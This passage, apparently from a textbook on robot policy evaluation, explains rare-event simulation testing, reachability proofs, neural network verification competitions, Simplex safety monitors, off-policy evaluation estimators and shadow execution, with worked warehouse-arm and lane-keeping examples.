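The biased traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from ordinary simulated traffic, within the precision of the experiment. An estimate within ±30% took an average of about 91,000 tests (about 23,000 simulated miles) instead of 190 million (47 million miles).

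Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual cars, so it could crash into them without hitting anything real. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that ordinary traffic would require over 20 million tests on each track.

However, they checked the weighted crash rates against another simulation, which they had built from driving data, rather than against crashes on real roads. If the simulated drivers are more careful than real ones, both rates will be too low. The scenarios varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather. One training method they tried also produced a test that underestimated the crash rate, the same danger as in the example of the intact packages.

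### Proving that a robot stops in time

No amount of sampling can show that a failure is impossible, but a proof sometimes can. Take a robot that drives towards a stopping line, with a wall 0.3 m beyond it. Let *x* be the robot's distance from the line, positive before the line and negative past it. The sensor reports *x* + *e*, where *e* is its error, and at each step the robot moves 5% of the reported distance. Its new distance is

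*x*′ = *x* − 0.05(*x* + *e*) = 0.95*x* − 0.05*e*.

One way to prove safety is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every position the robot could be in after a given number of steps. If the robot starts between 1 m and 2 m from the line and the error is at most 0.1 m in either direction, it will be between 0.945 m and 1.905 m away after one step, and between about 0.893 m and 1.815 m after two. If none of the sets for the first 100 steps touches the wall, the robot is safe for those steps.

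An *invariant* can cover any number of steps. It is a condition that, once true, remains true after every step. Here we can use *x* ≥ −0.1. If this holds now and *e* is at most 0.1, then

*x*′ ≥ 0.95 × (−0.1) − 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.1.

The robot starts in front of the line, so it never overshoots by more than 0.1 m and always stays at least 0.2 m from the wall.

If the error can reach 0.4 m, the same calculation guarantees only *x* ≥ −0.4, which is past the wall, so the proof no longer rules out contact. A failed proof doesn't always mean that an accident is possible, but in this case the robot would go from 2 m in front of the line to the wall in 62 steps if a badly mounted sensor had a constant error of 0.4 m.

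Random simulation would almost certainly miss this crash. If it draws each error independently and uniformly from −0.4 m to 0.4 m, the errors mostly cancel. The robot settles around the line with a standard deviation of under 4 cm, so the wall is about eight standard deviations away. A falsifier would find the crash easily, because every increase in the error moves the robot closer to the wall.

The proof for the better sensor depends on the 0.1 m limit, which the team can support only by measuring. By the rule of three, even if 3,000 independent readings all fall within the limit, up to 0.1% of readings could still exceed it. The proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as the equation describes, which it may not do on a wet floor.

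### Bounding a neural network's output

The stopping robot follows one line of arithmetic, but for a learned policy, a verifier has to bound a neural network's output over a range of inputs. Many networks consist of neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive.

Consider a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), and output *y* = *a* − *b*. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation puts *y* between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because *a* and *b* depend on the same *x* and can't take every combination of values. If we split the inputs at 0.5, then *y* = *x* in the lower half and *y* = 1 − *x* in the upper half, so *y* is between 0 and 0.5. Only the second calculation proves that *y* never falls below −0.2.

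Verifiers do the same on a larger scale. They compute loose bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeat. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on this approach and run it on graphics processors. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

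The first well-known success was on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. Researchers wrote ten requirements for the networks, which give 186 problems. The original attempts to solve them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

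Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but robot policies have grown much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the sizes of the competition's networks, to which the table adds OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action policy:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
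| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, the largest in VNN-COMP | 138 million |
| OpenVLA | about 7 billion |

OpenVLA is about 50 times the size of the largest network in the competition. It is roughly 100,000 times the size of the vision transformers, which are a more relevant comparison because OpenVLA is also a transformer. The team that supplied those transformers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could process them.

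Besides size, another obstacle is that the requirements for image networks usually cover only tiny changes around one particular image. Some of the VGG-16 problems change a single pixel. A benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. A knock could shift a warehouse camera by a centimetre, which is about a thousand times as far. Even a proof that a policy's action stays the same after such a knock wouldn't show that the action was safe.

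### Proofs about the whole loop

The ACAS Xu requirements concern one advisory at a time. To prove that two aircraft never come too close, a verifier also needs equations for how they move and must track the reachable set through many rounds of advice and response.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this closed-loop kind. One problem tests a related collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend, at four starting rates of descent. When the pilot always responded with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the verifier CORA proved the two slower descents safe and found violations for the two faster ones. When the pilot chose the worst permitted acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe. The networks gave advice by the same rules in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the assumption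 about the pilot.

Across all its tests, CORA proved 14 cases, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. In one undecided case, a spacecraft docking, simulated runs looked stable but the computed reachable set grew too large to be useful. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of starting conditions to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

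The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In another problem, a simulated robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, but 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs at a time. Both controllers were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and received the robot's exact position, angle and speed. The warehouse policy instead works from camera images of a heap of packages, and nobody has equations that predict those images.

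### A verified monitor around an unverified policy

The *Simplex architecture* pairs the learned policy with a simple fallback controller, such as one that brakes, and a monitor that switches between the two. The monitor lets the policy act only while the fallback could still prevent an accident. The team therefore has to verify only the monitor and the fallback, and their proof still holds when the policy is updated. This is useful for a fleet that updates its policy several times in an afternoon, because a proof about the policy itself would have to be redone each time.

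Suppose a mobile robot drives at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². Up to 0.1 seconds pass between a check and the start of braking. At full speed, the robot can travel 0.1 m before the brakes act and another 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking. If the sensor error is up to 0.1 m, the monitor has to brake the robot at that speed whenever the reported distance to a wall falls below 0.45 m. If the error can reach 0.4 m, the threshold rises to 0.75 m. A robot that has to pass 0.6 m from the wall at full speed would then stop every time, even if its policy had never hit anything.

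These needless interventions are the main drawback of the design, and they can far outnumber the useful ones. A fleet the size of Amazon's Robin makes 5 million picks a day. If one pick in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor on every arm stops all of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones, the fleet would have 50 useful stops a day and 25,000 needless ones. At ten seconds per stop, the fleet would lose about 69 hours of work a day to needless stops. To reduce them, the team has to improve the assumptions, for instance by fitting a better sensor or stronger brakes, because relaxing the threshold would invalidate the proof.

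A simple monitor also protects only against what it can measure. It can limit speed or force, but no short formula describes a bag that is about to slip. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) looks for signs of failure in the behaviour of vision-language-action policies, which a monitor could use as warnings. A monitor that learns these signs from data might catch the slipping bag, but the team would have to test it much as it tests the policy.

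### What each result entitles a team to claim

The stopping robot shows how the claims differ. Suppose the team has run a directed search of 10,000 error sequences, made 10,000 separate random runs, and written the proof for errors of up to 0.1 m:

| Result | What the team may claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The search found no contact | None of the 10,000 sequences it tried leads to contact in the simulator | A sequence that the search didn't try |
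| No random run ended in contact | With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of runs end in contact, if errors arise as they do in the simulation | Rarer contacts, or a different pattern of errors |
| The proof succeeded | No sequence of errors within the limit leads to contact, if the robot moves as the equation describes | Larger errors, a wet floor, or a mistake in the proof |

The team can't apply the rule of three to the directed search, because the search didn't draw its sequences at random from normal use. A search that finds no failures is better evidence if the same search has found failures that the team planted. Finding a failure is much more conclusive, because one valid counterexample disproves a claim that failure is impossible.

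Results from VNN-COMP 2025 show the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples and optimises inputs and may report that a requirement holds when it finds no violation. Under the strictest rules, the organisers credited it with 1,122 such answers. When they also accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only within a tiny rounding tolerance, 382 of those answers were counted as wrong. CORA, which computes bounds on the output, lost 18 of its 926 proofs under the same change.

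Verifiers have bugs too. Even under the strict rules, Kaulen and colleagues counted five answers from NeuralSAT and two from CORA that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The competition now includes problems with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that claims a proof for one of them is known to be wrong. In 2026, Vibecheck took second place. Its developers built the verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users wouldn't have to trust the verifier's own code.

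## Estimating a new policy from recorded data

By the time the candidate is ready, the warehouse has records of millions of picks by the working version. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how often the candidate would have succeeded in the same situations. The log contains only the outcomes of picks that the working version made, so the team has to give more weight to recorded picks that the candidate would also have made, fit a model that predicts the outcomes of other picks, or do both.

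### Reweighting the log

Suppose the working version chooses at random between gripping a package at its centre and near its edge, and the log holds 1,000 picks:

| Grip | Chance under the working version | Chance under the candidate | Recorded picks | Successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 90% | 40% | 900 | 810 | 0.44 |
| Edge | 10% | 60% | 100 | 95 | 6 |

The weight is the candidate's chance of choosing that grip divided by the working version's, as in importance sampling of test scenarios. The weighted successes add up to 810 × 0.44 + 95 × 6 = 930, so the candidate's estimated success rate is 93%, compared with 90.5% for the working version. Most of that estimate comes from the 100 edge grips. The usual measure of effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is about 265, so the 1,000 recorded picks give an estimate roughly as precise as 265 picks by the candidate itself would.

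When a rollout involves several decisions, their ratios multiply. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate for *n* recorded rollouts of *H* steps as

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *ρ*₁*ρ*₂…*ρ*_H · *R*ᵢ, where *ρ*ₜ = π_new(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ).

Here *R*ᵢ is the result of rollout *i*, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that a policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. The estimate is unbiased if the team knows the old policy's action probabilities and the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

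If the second condition fails, the error can be large. Suppose the working version always grips at the centre and succeeds 900 times out of 1,000. Each pick then has a weight of 0.4, which gives the candidate a success rate of 36% and a failure rate of 4%. The log has no data on the other 60% of the candidate's picks, so its real failure rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 64%. A team that looked only at the weighted failure rate would think the candidate much safer than the working version, which fails 10% of the time. Estimating the success rate is safer because it treats the picks missing from the log as failures.

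*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts. In this example it gives 90%, which amounts to assuming that edge grips work as well as centre grips. It is slightly biased even when the log covers every action, but has lower variance.

### Fifty decisions in a row

Suppose an arm receives ten commands a second for five seconds, so that one pick takes 50 decisions. At each step, the ratio *ρ* is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average ratio is 1, but the average squared ratio is (0.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 1.25. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight after *H* steps is 1.25^*H*, which is roughly how many recorded rollouts it takes to match the information from one rollout by the candidate:

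| Decisions per rollout | Recorded rollouts worth one by the candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 87 |
| 50 | about 70,000 |
| 100 | about 4.9 billion |

After 50 steps, a typical rollout has a weight below 0.001. About 3% of rollouts have a weight above 1, and on average these account for 97% of the total weight. An estimate from a log of 70,000 rollouts therefore depends mostly on a small fraction of them.

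Jiang and Li describe a step-wise version that weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. This helps when rewards are given during the task, but not when the only reward is for placing the package at the end.

Robin's choice of where to grip is a single decision, so the team could weight each pick separately and keep the variance from growing. But that estimates how the candidate would do on piles left by the working version. To include how the candidate's own picks change the pile, the team has to weight whole sequences of picks, and the variance grows again.

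### Fitting a value model

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It trains a network *Q*(*s*, *a*) to predict the eventual result if the arm takes action *a* in situation *s* and the candidate makes every later decision. Training starts from *Q*₀ = 0 and proceeds in rounds. In round *k*, the network learns to match this target for every recorded step:

*r* + *γ* *Q*ₖ₋₁(*s*′, π(*s*′)).

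Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the next recorded situation, and π(*s*′) is the action the candidate would take there. The discount factor *γ* reduces the value of later rewards and is 1 if the team cares only about eventual success.

For example, suppose a box lies under a plastic bag, and the candidate would move the bag and then grip the box at its centre. In the log, once the bag is out of the way, centre grips succeed 90% of the time and edge grips 50%. The first round learns these two success rates. The second round gives moving the bag a value of 90%, because the candidate would grip the centre next. The second round can use recordings in which the working version moved the bag and then gripped the edge, whereas importance sampling would give those recordings a weight of zero.

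The estimate usually varies much less from one log to another, but it can be biased. If the candidate would choose an action that is rare in the log, the network has to extrapolate its value, and later rounds use that estimate to value earlier decisions. An overestimate of half a percentage point in each of 50 rounds can add up to 25 points. Jiang and Li point out that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

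The fitted values also depend on how the log records failure. A recording often ends at a time limit, even if the arm would have succeeded a few seconds later. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) explain in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that treating such recordings as failures makes a policy look worse than it is. They learn values from successful rollouts, then use those values to correct the estimates for similar situations in rollouts that timed out. Their method evaluates a policy from its own recordings, so the warehouse team could use it on the working version but not on a candidate that has never run.

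### Combining the two

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the fitted model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average over the log of

*V̂*(*s*) + *ρ*(*r* − *Q̂*(*s*, *a*)),

where *V̂*(*s*) is the model's prediction for the candidate's choices in situation *s*. In the first grip example, suppose the model correctly predicts 90% success for centre grips but predicts only 80% for edge grips. Its estimate for the candidate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 80% = 84%. Recorded edge grips did 15 points better than predicted, make up a tenth of the log and have a weight of 6, so the correction is 9 points. The result is 93%, as before.

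This resembles the correction of simulated results with paired real trials, except that reweighted records take the place of the trials. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the weights or the model is right. For a sequence of decisions, Jiang and Li work backwards from the last step:

*V*ₜ = *V̂*(*s*ₜ) + *ρ*ₜ(*r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *Q̂*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

A good model makes the term in brackets small, which reduces the variance. But even a perfect model can't predict chance events, such as whether a particular bag slips, and the formula still multiplies the resulting prediction errors by the weights. Long rollouts with unpredictable outcomes therefore remain difficult to evaluate. And if the log contains no edge grips, nothing corrects the model's guess about them.

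Jiang and Li also warn that the estimate can be biased if the team trained the candidate on the same records. Training favours actions that happened to go well in those records, so the team should set some records aside for evaluation.

### Exact actions without an exact match

Many robot policies are deterministic and output continuous numbers. If the candidate would grip a package 31.42 mm from its edge and the nearest recorded grip is at 31.57 mm, that record gets a weight of zero, as does practically every other record. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) shows that standard importance sampling and doubly robust methods fail for these policies because the ratio they need doesn't exist.

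The usual way to get more usable records is a *kernel*, which counts recorded actions close to the candidate policy's as well as exact matches. A wider kernel lowers variance by using more records, but it adds bias because the extra actions may have different results. This tradeoff gets much worse as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose recorded actions are spread evenly, and the team accepts those within 5% of the full range on either side of the candidate's value. With one dimension, it keeps 10% of the records. With seven, one for each joint of a typical research arm, it keeps one in 10 million for a single step. In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) reduce the error by learning how far the kernel should reach in each direction.

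Fitted Q evaluation does not require the new policy's actions to match those in the log, because the network estimates a value for any action. This makes it convenient for robots, but it also produces an estimate even when the log contains nothing similar.

The old policy can also make estimation difficult. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that companies often can't record action probabilities, for instance when a learned model works alongside hand-written rules. A team can estimate the probabilities by training a network to imitate the old policy, but errors in these estimates distort every weight. If the rules always choose the same action in a given situation, the data contain no alternatives to learn from.

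### A lower bound that can serve as a gate

An estimate of 93% is of little use to a gate unless the team knows how far off it might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a lower bound on a policy's performance instead. The difficulty is that a few recorded rollouts may have enormous weights. They cap each weighted result at a value *c*, which can only lower the average and so keeps the bound valid. If *Ȳ* is the average of *n* capped results and *s*² their variance, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true performance is at least

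*Ȳ* − √(2*s*² ln(2/*δ*)/*n*) − 7*c* ln(2/*δ*)/(3(*n* − 1)).

The cap must be low enough to keep the last term small but high enough to avoid discarding too much of the average. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest. The bound holds even if the new policy takes actions missing from the log, because results are never negative and the missing ones count as zero.

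The test used a simple simulated task in which a car has to climb a hill, with 20 steps per rollout. From 100,000 recorded rollouts, the average weighted result was 0.191 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new 95% lower bound was 0.154, while a standard bound that has to allow for the largest possible weight was −5,831,000.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, uses estimates from recorded data to decide whether to accept a new policy. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is no higher than the user's limit.

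The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. In a second test, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator fitted to real data from a company's website, where each rollout consisted of 20 choices of advertisement. The old policy produced 0.0765 clicks per rollout and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. The bound first exceeded the old policy's result after 2 million rollouts, when it was only 0.077, and rose to 0.0803 after 5 million. Two million rollouts contain 40 million decisions. A fleet of Robin's size makes that many in eight days, but a single arm making one pick every five seconds would need more than six years.

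*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that robotics has too little data for such bounds and uses approximate ones instead. Bootstrapping resamples the recorded rollouts many times and measures how much the estimate varies. This gives tighter bounds from less data, but without the same guarantee. If the log contains none of the rare rollouts with large weights, resampling can't produce them.

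### Benchmarks and real robots

Early comparisons used simulated tasks, where researchers could run the new policy to find its true performance. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was consistently best. A hybrid of importance weights and fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 23.7%, and the best pure importance-sampling method in 4.7%. Long rollouts and large differences between the old and new policies made all the methods less accurate.

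Two years later, Fu and colleagues released a benchmark called DOPE with harder simulated tasks, including walking robots and a robot hand. It provides between 10 and 96 policies for each task and measures the error in each policy's estimated performance, the accuracy of the resulting ranking, and the performance gap between the policy chosen from the estimates and the best one available. One half of the benchmark uses recordings that cover the policies' behaviour well, and the other half includes recordings that may not.

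*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) objects that DOPE takes its candidate policies from successive stages of one training run, which makes them less varied than those a team might face. This objection applies best to the half of DOPE with poorer coverage. In 2023, the best method on DOPE was still similar in kind to those in the original comparison, but *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that a 2024 method that learns how situations change significantly improved on them.

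*Physical AI* cites a real-robot test of off-policy classification, which scores grasping policies using a learned *Q* function. Across 15 models, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success, compared with 0.48 for the network's training error. The models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, so many were easy to tell apart. It is much harder to tell whether a candidate is two percentage points better than the working version.

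Fitted Q evaluation now helps researchers choose which policies to run on robots. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) uses it to select the saved version of a navigation policy to deploy. *RoboFQE* (2026) uses it to rank policies that work from camera images and to decide whether a policy's estimated value exceeds a minimum. A team setting that minimum has to account for the discount factor, because a minimum discounted value isn't a minimum success rate. With *γ* = 0.99, a certain success after 100 steps has a discounted value of only 0.37.

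A less demanding check compares the candidate's actions with those in recorded human demonstrations. It ignores outcomes, so it isn't off-policy evaluation, and it ranked policies poorly in the SIMPLER study. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Critical Interval MSE* that most of the measured error comes from movements that hardly matter, such as how high the arm lifts a bottle while carrying it. They had an AI agent mark the critical moments, such as the grasp, and measured the error only there, after small adjustments for timing and smoothing.

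Among 27 policies in simulation, this raised the strength of the rank correlation with success from 0.61 to 0.87. Huang and colleagues then tried it on a real arm, with four policies for each task. In this table, 1 means that the policies with the smallest errors performed best:

| Task | New surroundings, all moments | New surroundings, critical moments | New objects, all moments | New objects, critical moments |
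|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Arrange a mouse | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fold a towel | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Unplug | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Scoring policies on critical moments identified the best policy in four of the eight settings, and scoring them on whole recordings did so in two. With four policies, a random ranking would be entirely correct one time in 24. For the towel and plug tasks, different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, so a policy could score badly because it had learned another person's style. A warehouse candidate that has found a better way to grip could also score badly because it differs from the recordings.

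### Hidden causes and individual picks

A log can also mislead if it omits something that affected the old policy's decisions. Suppose the old policy uses a weight sensor and grips only light packages near the edge, but the log doesn't include the weight. Edge grips will look excellent, so a candidate that uses them on heavy packages will get a good estimate but drop the packages.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) recorded 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, each treated for up to 20 steps by a policy with access to their full state. They then deleted the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the records and trained a new policy on the rest. Weighted importance sampling and a learned model both rated the new policy above the old one, but it did much worse when they ran it in the simulator.

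To find out why, they asked what would have happened to each recorded patient. A *structural causal model* treats an outcome as a fixed function of the situation, the action and some hidden chance influences. The method infers which influences fit the recorded outcome, keeps them the same, and changes the action. The difficulty is that many such models fit the same data. Suppose the working version fails on 80 of 1,000 picks, and the candidate would fail on 50:

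| Assumption | Old failures avoided | Old successes that would now fail |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate never fails where the old version succeeded | 30 of 80 | 0 of 920 |
| Chance affects the two versions independently | 76 of 80 | 46 of 920 |
| The candidate fails only where the old version succeeded | 80 of 80 | 50 of 920 |

The overall failure rate is 5% in every row. Even a large live trial couldn't distinguish the rows, because an arm can't make two different first picks from the same pile. A team that wants to know whether the candidate would have prevented last month's accident therefore has to make an assumption that can't be tested with data.

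Oberst and Sontag assume *counterfactual stability*, which means that a different outcome could have replaced the recorded one only if the new action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the recorded outcome's. For two outcomes, this implies the first row of the table. The assumption is reasonable if a better grip helps every package a little, but not if it helps boxes and hurts bags.

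The individual cases were still useful, although their average was as overoptimistic as the other estimates. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but the model predicted that they would have survived under the new policy. When the missing measurements were restored to one of these records, it showed the new policy stopping treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The warehouse team could similarly review video of the failed picks that its model predicts the candidate would have completed.

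### When the log can veto or approve

The log can justify rejecting a candidate if it contains many picks like the candidate's and those picks went badly. The team should base a rejection on an upper bound on the success rate, since a low estimate may only mean that the log is incomplete. For single decisions, the average weight helps to distinguish a poor candidate from an incomplete log. It should be close to 1. In the centre-only example it is 0.4 because the log covers only 40% of the candidate's choices, so the resulting estimated success rate of 36% is no reason to reject the candidate.

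Approving a candidate from recorded data requires that the working version tried everything the candidate would do, with known probabilities, and that the log includes everything that influenced the working version's choices. The lower bound on the candidate's estimated success rate must also exceed the required rate. A choice between a few grips can meet these conditions, but a sequence of 50 continuous commands almost never will. A candidate that meets them should still advance only to a canary trial.

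Estimating the rate of rare failures requires even more data. If all 1,000 picks in the first example had succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the working version's failure rate. But the candidate uses edge grips 60% of the time, and 100 edge grips without a failure give an upper bound of only about 3% on their failure rate. The candidate could therefore still fail on 1.8% of its picks.

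The team can improve the log's coverage by having the working version choose some grips at random, as Amazon did for one of Robin's training sets. But random grips can fail more often than normal ones. If the difference is ten percentage points, collecting 41,000 random grips adds about 4,100 failed picks.

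## Shadow execution

In shadow execution, the candidate processes live piles while the current version moves the arm. The candidate runs on the computer it will use after release and has to produce its output in time.

### Setting up a shadow run

For the warehouse arm, a shadow run has five steps:

1. The cameras send each image to both versions.
2. Both versions choose a pick, but only the working version's choice reaches the motors.
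3. The system logs the image, both choices, the times at which they arrived, and the outcome of the pick the arm made.
4. A program measures how far apart the two choices are.
5. Engineers review a selection of the cases that differ.

The candidate must be unable to move the arm even if its software malfunctions. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) has a measurement mode that electronically disconnects all actuator interfaces but keeps the sensors and computers on, so the driving software can run in "ghost mode". The warehouse team can't disconnect the arm's motors, because the working version needs them, but it can block the candidate from sending motor commands.

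The log also has to pair choices made at the same time. Suppose the belt moves at 0.5 m/s and the program compares the candidate's choice with one the working version made 0.1 seconds later. Even if both chose the same spot on the same package, the two points would appear 5 cm apart. In sample code for a network controller, Bista stores a timestamp with both actions. Another listing records whether a safety check would have allowed the proposed action, and why.

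One simple measure of disagreement divides the difference in each part of the action by a tolerance and takes the largest result:

*d* = maxⱼ |*a*ⱼ,new − *a*ⱼ,old| / *τ*ⱼ.

With tolerances of 2 cm for the grip point and 15° for the gripper's angle, picks that are 3 cm and 5° apart have *d* = 1.5 and count as different. If the versions choose different packages, the distance between grip points means little, so those cases need their own category.

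An arm that picks every five seconds makes 17,280 picks a day. If the versions disagree on 8% of them, engineers have about 1,400 cases to review. A disagreement doesn't show which version was wrong. Engineers might start with proposals that break a safety rule, then look at unfamiliar packages and picks the working version failed. A random sample of agreements is also worth reviewing, since two versions trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

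### Predicting the risk of an action nobody took

Bista gives a *shadow-risk score* that compares the two actions:

Δ = *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*_new) − *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*_old).

Here *Ĉ*(*s*, *a*) is a calibrated prediction of the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*. A positive score means the candidate's action has a higher predicted cost than the working version's. For example, if the cost is the chance of dropping a package, and the prediction is 5% for the candidate's pick and 8% for the working version's, the score is −3 percentage points.

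The score's accuracy depends on the predictor's estimate for an action that didn't happen. The log records only what followed the working version's pick, so the predictor may have no examples of the grip the candidate chooses. Suppose the real chance of a drop with that grip is 12%. The correct score is then +4 points, and the predicted score has the wrong sign. An error that affected both predictions equally would cancel out, but this one affects only the candidate's. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem with actions missing from the log.

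An average score can also hide rare dangers. If the score is −1 point on 99% of picks and +50 points on the other 1%, the average is about −0.5 points, which looks like an improvement. The team should also look at the highest scores.

Bista advises continuing the shadow run until the score is stable across different traffic conditions and failures. A stable score can still be too high, so a gate also needs a limit. In an example elsewhere in the textbook, the shadow risk must stay below a threshold for 48 hours of replay before a canary trial. For the warehouse, 48 quiet hours in March would provide little evidence about the risk during the December rush.

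### From virtual cars to Tesla's fleet

In 2015, Wachenfeld and Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed a version for driverless cars called *virtual assessment of automation in field operation*, or VAAFO. A person or an existing automated system drives a real car while a virtual automated car receives the same sensor data and makes its own decisions, but has no access to the actuators. *Gaining Knowledge on Automated Driving's Safety* (Junietz, Wachenfeld and colleagues, 2019), to which both engineers contributed, describes VAAFO as "risk-free".

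*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) proposes using shadow execution in customers' cars to speed up testing. A *criticality index* measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation is and triggers a recording when necessary. The paper demonstrates the method on two simulated cases and one real one. These show that the method can find dangerous situations, but they don't measure what share it misses.

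Such a trigger is useful because a car can't store all its data. If its cameras produce 40 MB a second, a full day comes to about 3.5 TB. A *ring buffer*, which continually overwrites its oldest data, needs only 1.2 GB to hold the last 30 seconds. When a trigger fires, the car saves the buffer, including the moments before the event.

*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose this kind of data selection on mass-produced cars, under the name "shadow mode". Tesla described one use in a September 2016 blog post about radar. The car would record when it would have braked for an object, compare that with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past the object, such as an overhead sign, Tesla would add it to a list of objects that didn't require braking.

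At a 2019 investor presentation, Tesla described another use of shadow mode, in which a network predicted whether a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Shadow mode is well suited to checking such predictions because the other driver's behaviour soon shows whether they were right, and that behaviour doesn't depend on the network's output. The mistakes provide new training examples.

In October 2016, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the broader claim that shadow mode would show when the software would have prevented or caused an accident, and said these statistics could help persuade regulators. However, the log contains only what happened under the actual driver, so what would have happened with the software driving must be inferred. Tesla doesn't appear to have published shadow data that would let outsiders check the claim.

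### How a 2 cm error leaves the lane

The main limit of shadow execution is that the candidate never has to deal with the results of its own actions. Suppose a lane-keeping policy runs in shadow while a person drives. The lane is 3.6 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so the car can drift 90 cm from the centre before it reaches a line. Ten times a second, the policy proposes a new position. If the car is now *x* centimetres to the right of the centre, the proposal is

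*x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + 2.

The policy corrects a fraction *k* of the car's offset at each step but adds a constant 2 cm error, perhaps because the camera is slightly crooked.

The driver keeps the car in the centre, so *x* is always 0 and the logged error is 2 cm at every step. The average error is still 2 cm after an hour, or 36,000 steps. When the policy drives, each step starts where the last one ended, so after *n* steps the offset is (2/*k*)(1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ) cm, or 2*n* cm if *k* is zero.

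| Offset corrected per step | Error in shadow | Result when the policy drives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cm | Reaches the line after 4.5 seconds |
| 2% | 2 cm | Reaches the line after 11.4 seconds |
| 10% | 2 cm | Settles 20 cm from the centre |

A safe policy and two that leave the lane get the same score on the shadow log. Real drivers wander a little, so a longer analysis could estimate *k* near the centre. But few drivers drift 60 cm, so the camera's view at that offset may be out-of-distribution for a policy trained on ordinary driving. A policy that corrects small offsets well could therefore still correct large ones badly.

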